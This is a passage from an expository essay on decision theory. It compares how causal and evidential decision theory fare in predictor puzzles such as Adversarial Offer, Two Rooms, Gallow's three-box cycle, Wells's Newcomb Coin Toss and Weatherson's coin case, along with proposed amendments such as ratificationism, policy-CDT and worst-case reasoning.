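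Spencer's case is called Two Rooms. The first room contains $35. In the second, the agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. A predictor has put all $100 in one box if he expected her to take the other, or $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. CDT's expected values for the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. The causalist foresees that she would probably pick an empty box in the second room, so she takes the $35, even though she could have had $40 for certain. She forgoes $5 rather than losing money, but she does so for the same reason that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer pays the $0.20.

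Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* argues that a causalist can be made to lose by buying a bet and then undoing the purchase. It uses a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which a traveller must stay in the city or flee, and Death has predicted where he will be and is waiting there. A causalist who is equally likely to do either gives himself a 50% chance of survival. While he is choosing, he is offered a side bet for 1 unit of utility that pays 3 if he survives. He buys it because he expects to gain half a unit. Once he has acted, he expects to die, so he accepts half a unit in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. The two payments of 3 cancel out if he survives, so he loses half a unit whether he lives or dies.

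The agent foresees the second deal, but refusing the side bet wouldn't protect him. He would still be offered the deal and make the promise, and would have nothing to cover it if he survived. Demski has since revised this version.

### How predictable does the buyer have to be?

Adversarial Offer needs very little predictive accuracy, which weakens a reply the causalist might make, that nobody could predict her well enough to run these schemes. A causalist always buys one of the two boxes, so a seller who guessed at random would be right half the time. Suppose the seller is right with probability ½ + ε, where ε is her advantage over guessing, and puts $x in the box she expects the buyer not to take. The buyer gets the money with probability ½ − ε, so the seller profits on average if x is below 2/(1 − 2ε). The buyer thinks that at least one box has at least an even chance of containing the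 money, so she will buy if x is above 2. Whenever ε is positive, some values of x meet both conditions.

For example, if the predictions are 55% accurate, the seller can put in any amount between $2 and about $2.22. At $2.10, the causalist values the better-looking box at $1.05 or more and buys it, and the seller keeps about 5 cents on average.

People are often this predictable even when they have a reason not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where most players fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

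A defender of CDT could say that someone who falls into such patterns isn't following CDT, because following it would require her to outguess the seller or act randomly. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply with a case in which the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code. However clever the program is, the seller can run the code and predict the purchase perfectly. The defender would have to say that no such program could follow CDT, which seems a strange limit on a theory of rational choice. In principle, the same applies to any physical agent that chooses deterministically, since a perfect copy would make the same choice.

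A better reply is that the buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin. If the seller can't predict how it lands, the chosen box has at least an even chance of holding $3, so the buyer gains at least 50 cents on average from the original offer.

But CDT doesn't tell the buyer to toss a coin. The value of letting a coin decide is the average of the two boxes' values, which can't be higher than the value of the better box. She is indifferent to tossing only when the boxes look equally good to her. Even then, CDT allows her to break the tie alphabetically, and if she does, the seller can exploit her.

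Other causalists toss coins when they are indifferent, and the seller must change the rules to exploit them. She might leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss. That would stop the buyer from profiting, but the seller might not profit either. A causalist who thinks the seller probably predicted a toss will think both boxes are probably empty, and CDT then lets the causalist refuse to buy.

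Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest solution to random choice is for the seller to watch the buyer and empty the boxes if she sees him choosing at random. Tossing a coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so it is irrational under CDT. The buyer goes back to picking a box deliberately and loses 25 cents on average, as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer also sketch a scheme in which the seller doesn't watch the buyer, but raises the possible prize to make up for his suspicion that the boxes are empty.

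Oesterheld and Conitzer think that detecting whether someone is choosing at random is no less realistic than predicting a deliberate choice, though it may seem unfair to let the seller do this, especially if the buyer randomises in her head. If she uses an actual coin, detection is surely easier than prediction. The original offer needs only slight predictive accuracy to exploit a causalist who doesn't randomise, but to exploit one who does, the seller must also be able to detect the randomising or know enough about her beliefs to adjust the prize.

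## Can causalists avoid the losses or justify them?

A causalist who accepts that someone could set up Adversarial Offer might try to amend CDT so that she refuses the boxes but still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer test several such amendments, and the most obvious ones don't work.

### Requiring a ratifiable choice

Ratificationism allows an agent to choose only ratifiable options. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, and in Psycho-Insurance a causalist who picks the best ratifiable option avoids the certain loss. Adversarial Offer has no ratifiable option, because if the buyer expects to take one box, the other looks better, and if she expects to take neither, both look worth buying.

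In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz thinks a causalist in this position should stay undecided. Something will eventually tip her towards one box or the other, and if the seller can't foresee what, she expects to gain 50 cents, just as she would by tossing a coin. That is more than an evidentialist gets by refusing, and it leaves the causalist no reason to pay on Monday to cancel Tuesday's offer.

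If the seller can foresee how her indecision will end, even indecision is unstable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that refusing is still better than buying, but could understand the view that no option is then either permissible or forbidden. Both answers raise problems. CDT's formula always rates at least one box above refusing, so the intuition needs other support. And if buying a box on Tuesday isn't irrational, a causalist who expects to do it has good reason to pay the 20 cents on Monday, as Schwarz accepts.

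An unpredictable coin would give the buyer a ratifiable option, taking each box with a probability of 50%. That option would not be ratifiable if the seller left both boxes empty after predicting a toss. The ratificationist could insist that nobody can predict even whether she will randomise, but Oesterheld and Conitzer think that she might then just as well deny that Newcomb problems are possible or relevant.

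### Following an earlier commitment

The certain loss in the opt-out case arises because the buyer on Monday disagrees with the choice she will make on Tuesday. One way to avoid it is for her to act on Tuesday as she would have committed herself on Monday to act, even though she had no way to commit. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. On Monday she has four policies: pay to cancel the offer, or refuse to pay and then buy B1, B2 or neither. Whatever the seller predicted, refusing to pay and buying neither leaves her 20 cents better off than paying to cancel, so she never pays to cancel.

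She still buys a box, though. Adversarial Offer has only one decision in it, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an option, and buying looks at least 50 cents better than refusing. In the opt-out case, the amendment even increases her loss, from a certain 20 cents to an average of 25 cents.

It is also unclear how far back the imagined commitment should go. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. On Thursday a causalist would want to commit to one-boxing, since the commitment would affect the scan and therefore the contents of the box. If policy-CDT places the commitment at her first decision, she must one-box on Saturday, but only because the peppermint gave her a decision to make before the scan. Or suppose that the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision for him. They share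 a bank account, their beliefs and their decision theory, and if they both follow standard CDT, she pays the 20 cents to keep him away from the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't know what policy-CDT should recommend to this couple.

Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, suggests a related amendment in response to Spencer's sequential problem. Rothfus attributes the problem to causalists valuing their present acts differently from their future ones, and proposes a version of CDT that values both in the same way.

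### Judging each option by its worst case

The buyer in Adversarial Offer might consider a set of probabilities for each prediction rather than a single one, including some on which B1 is probably empty and some on which B2 is. She can then cautiously judge each option by its lowest expected payoff across the set. If the lowest chance of money is 25% for each box, the lowest expected payoff of each purchase is −$0.25, so she refuses both. She can foresee this on Monday, so she doesn't pay to cancel the offer either.

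She also still two-boxes. If her probability that the million is there ranges from 10% to 90%, one-boxing is worth $100,000 in the worst case and two-boxing is worth $101,000. The rule respects causal dominance in general, because an option that pays more in every state also has a higher worst-case value.

The drawback is that she turns down both of two roughly opposite bets: whenever one box is empty, the other is full. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one bet from such a pair. But Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Seamus Bradley, who argues that people with imprecise probabilities shouldn't follow this rule and can avoid Dutch books by ignoring it.

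However, the same caution loses money in Psycho-Insurance. Suppose the agent is confident enough in the predictor to take the bet at the second stage, but her probability that the predictor expected her to press the button ranges from 10% to 90%. Pressing costs her 50 cents overall, while not pressing costs her $1.30 in the worst case. She therefore presses the button and takes a certain loss, although she could have avoided any loss. In Newcomb Insurance, with the same range of probabilities, she two-boxes and bets "right" for a certain $25, which is $50 less than she could have had. Worst-case reasoning therefore answers Oesterheld and Conitzer's objection but not Ahmed's, whereas picking the best ratifiable option avoids Ahmed's Dutch book but not the loss in Adversarial Offer.

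### Gallow's defence of the loss

Neither rule helps in Gallow's three-box cycle, where a causalist pays $60 to swap her box for the next one. With an infallible predictor, the next box is always worth $100 more than the one she holds, so anyone who respects causal dominance when offered the swap will pay.

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow gives a version in which the predictor is right only 80% of the time. Swapping then looks $10 better than keeping the box, instead of $40, and the agent still pays to swap. Her final box is worth $0 on average, so she loses $60 on average. Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help, because she will want to swap whichever box she takes first.

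The CDT agent will even pay to change the order in which she sees the boxes. In a choice between two boxes, she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If she can either take A or go on to choose between B and C, she takes A, because she knows she would otherwise choose C. If she can either take B or go on to choose between A and C, she takes B, because she knows she would otherwise choose A. She prefers B to A by $70, so she will pay $60 to get the second arrangement instead of the first.

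Circular preferences like these normally count as irrational, as with Alex and the three computers. Gallow replies that a third box is relevant to comparing the other two if it completes a circle, so the agent needn't violate any sensible principle about irrelevant alternatives. (Gallow adds that orthodox CDT has trouble with such principles elsewhere, citing James Joyce's 2018 discussion of another of Ahmed's cases, "Dicing with Death".) But she still loses $60, and Gallow doesn't blame the predictor for the loss. Someone indifferent between the boxes would keep the $60 in the same circumstances.

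Gallow instead advises causalists to accept the loss as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by putting another cow on a shared pasture, and together they ruin it. An agent who can't bind her later self is like a series of separate people who each choose rationally but can't control one another. On this view, her loss doesn't show that any of her choices was irrational.

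Schwarz agrees that separate rational choices can end badly, but doubts that this case is an example. Herders ruin the pasture because each wants a bigger herd. They would not ruin it if they cared only about their total income, and the agent's earlier and later selves both care only about her total winnings. Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. Box A is empty if the predictor expects an evidentialist to take it, but holds the bill if the predictor expects a causalist to take it. The causalist then pays $60 to avoid a box that was worse for her than for the evidentialist.

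This is a weaker excuse than the one two-boxers give in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz concedes that the causalist's options at the first stage are, strictly speaking, no worse than the evidentialist's. Both face one empty box, one with $100 and one with a bill, and the causalist could have taken for free the box she later pays for.

### How far the defence reaches

Newcomb Insurance fits Gallow's description fairly well. The agent makes two choices, can't commit to the second while making the first, and would rather have made a different sequence of choices.

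In the three-box cycle, a causalist who could bind herself not to swap would save $60. But in the opt-out case, a causalist who could bind herself on Monday would commit to buying a box, as policy-CDT showed, and would do slightly worse than if she had paid the 20 cents. Her inability to make commitments therefore can't be the whole explanation of her loss in that case.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also object that, although a rational agent's recommendations can change over time, nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday in the opt-out case to explain the change. Before the predictor examines her, a causalist will pay to commit herself to one-boxing, and afterwards she two-boxes because she can no longer affect what is in the box. Similarly, an evidentialist plans to one-box but takes both boxes once she has seen what is in them. In each of these cases, an event between the two choices explains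 the change. In the opt-out case, the only difference is that the buyer is predicting her purchase on Monday and making it on Tuesday. Someone who really thinks of her as two people may find that difference sufficient, since Monday's buyer is then in much the same position as the wife who pays to keep her husband away from the boxes.

Treating the agent as two people doesn't help with Adversarial Offer, because she makes only one choice. It is also unconvincing to dismiss the case as irrelevant, like a test of a car under water. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the merits of CDT.

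The remaining option for causalists is to say that buying is correct. A causalist can insist that she expects to gain at least 50 cents, and that only the evidentialist's calculation gives a 25-cent loss. This is consistent, but her average result over many purchases would match the evidentialist's figure. If she bought a box every week from a seller who was right 75% of the time, only about a quarter of her boxes would contain money. She would have to expect the same record from her future purchases and still believe, each week, that at least one of the boxes in front of her had at least an even chance of containing money.

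### Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss

Another causalist reply is that evidentialists lose money too. Wells argues this with an extended version of the coin-toss game. In this version, a box holds either a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and the agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it.

After the coin has settled what is in the box, a predictor guesses whether the agent will pay for it, and then sets a light:

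- If the box holds the check and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and the predictor expects her to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise the predictor tosses another coin to decide.

The agent may look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. If the predictor is infallible, the average payoffs by EDT's standard, once she has seen the light, are:

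| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

For example, if the light is on and she pays, the predictor must have expected her to pay. Given that prediction, the light would have been off if the box held the bill. So she is certain to get the check, and makes $3,000 after paying. If she takes the box for free with the light on, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill.

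An evidentialist who looks at the light therefore pays for the box whatever she sees. Before she looks, she has learned nothing about the original coin toss, so she values paying for the box at −$2,000 and taking it for free at $1,000. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then takes the box for free, and averages −$1,000. A causalist takes the box for free whether or not she looks, because paying $3,000 can't change what is inside, and she averages $1,000.

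Wells considers this a fair comparison because the first coin toss gives both women the same chance of finding the check, before the predictor does anything. The evidentialist ends up poorer because of what she did, whereas one-boxers in Newcomb's problem may be richer only because they had better options. Wells finds no good reply to the argument and gives up EDT.

An evidentialist can at least defend paying for the box after seeing the light. Among people who saw the light in the same state, those who pay end up $333 better off on average. They do worse overall only because the light is on for them a quarter of the time, compared with three quarters of the time for those who take the box for free. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The causalist will say that comparing people by what the light showed is misleading,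 since the predictor set the light partly by guessing what they would do. The two sides therefore still disagree about which comparison is fair.

According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Ahmed objected in his 2020 reply to Wells that the two agents aren't in the same situation at the first stage, because the evidentialist knows that she will later follow EDT and the causalist knows that she will later follow CDT. Weatherson answers that the agents in Newcomb's problem aren't in the same situation either, since the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If that difference makes a comparison unfair, evidentialists also can't criticize two-boxers for ending up with less money.

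The evidentialist could also say that she loses only because she can't bind herself to look at the light and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist can't bind herself either, and still does better, so this inability can't explain the difference. But that reply works equally well against Gallow's defence of CDT. Evidentialists in the three-box cycle can't bind themselves either, yet they keep their $60. Gallow recognises this and concludes that a causalist who accepts the defence must give up Wells's argument against EDT. An evidentialist can then use the same defence.

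Causalists, like evidentialists, will sometimes pay to avoid free information. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) notes in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that orthodox CDT can also forbid an agent to collect free evidence when collecting it would itself be a sign of something bad. Wells describes bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees, who win 90% of the time, and the Red Sox. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the agent will win it. A causalist who hears that she will lose can't settle on either team, because as soon as she expects to back one, she should expect the other to win. She therefore pays a small fee at the start to silence the predictor, as an evidentialist would.

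### Weatherson's coin and the general result

Weatherson offers a case to which Ahmed's objection doesn't apply. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses heads or tails. The chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
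| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

The demon has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the chooser would announce for each side of the coin. If those two announcements differ, the demon can work out how the coin landed. If they are the same, or if the chooser does something unexpected, the demon guesses at random.

Everyone announces "Up" on heads, and the demon knows it. On tails, an evidentialist compares the average of 34 for "Up" with the 44 for "Down", assuming in each case that the demon foresaw her announcement. She announces "Down". Her announcement therefore reveals how the coin landed, and she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

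Gallow's revised version of CDT gives different advice. It compares how much each option would improve on the other, supposing the agent chose it. If she announces "Up" on tails, she should expect 34 where "Down" would have given her 22, an improvement of 12. If she announces "Down", she should expect 44 where "Up" would have given her 40, an improvement of only 4. She therefore announces "Up" on both heads and tails, the demon learns nothing, and she averages 127.

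This doesn't separate EDT from every causal theory because, as Weatherson notes, some causalists also favour "Down" here and end up with 42. The evidentialist makes much less than she might have, but she doesn't lose anything in absolute terms.

Weatherson uses the case to argue that evidentialists can't consistently appeal to their wealth in Newcomb's problem, not to argue against EDT. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, the evidentialist would be richer on average, but both agents would choose as before. They disagree only about what to do on tails, and the 400 is available only on heads. So which theory makes more money depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to the choice they disagree about. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, similarly argues that wealth in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT, because evidentialists are less successful in other kinds of problem.

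*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* extends the charge of dynamic inconsistency to every theory that satisfies its two postulates. This might excuse both CDT and EDT, since inconsistency would then be a poor reason to prefer one to the other. Wells accepts a principle of this kind, on which a bad consequence doesn't count against any particular theory if no theory can spare an agent that consequence unless she can bind herself. But the principle doesn't cover the losses in the three-box cycle and Newcomb Coin Toss, because an evidentialist avoids the first and a causalist avoids the second without binding herself. Nor can the causalist use the paper's result to defend a single purchase, because the result concerns sequences of choices.
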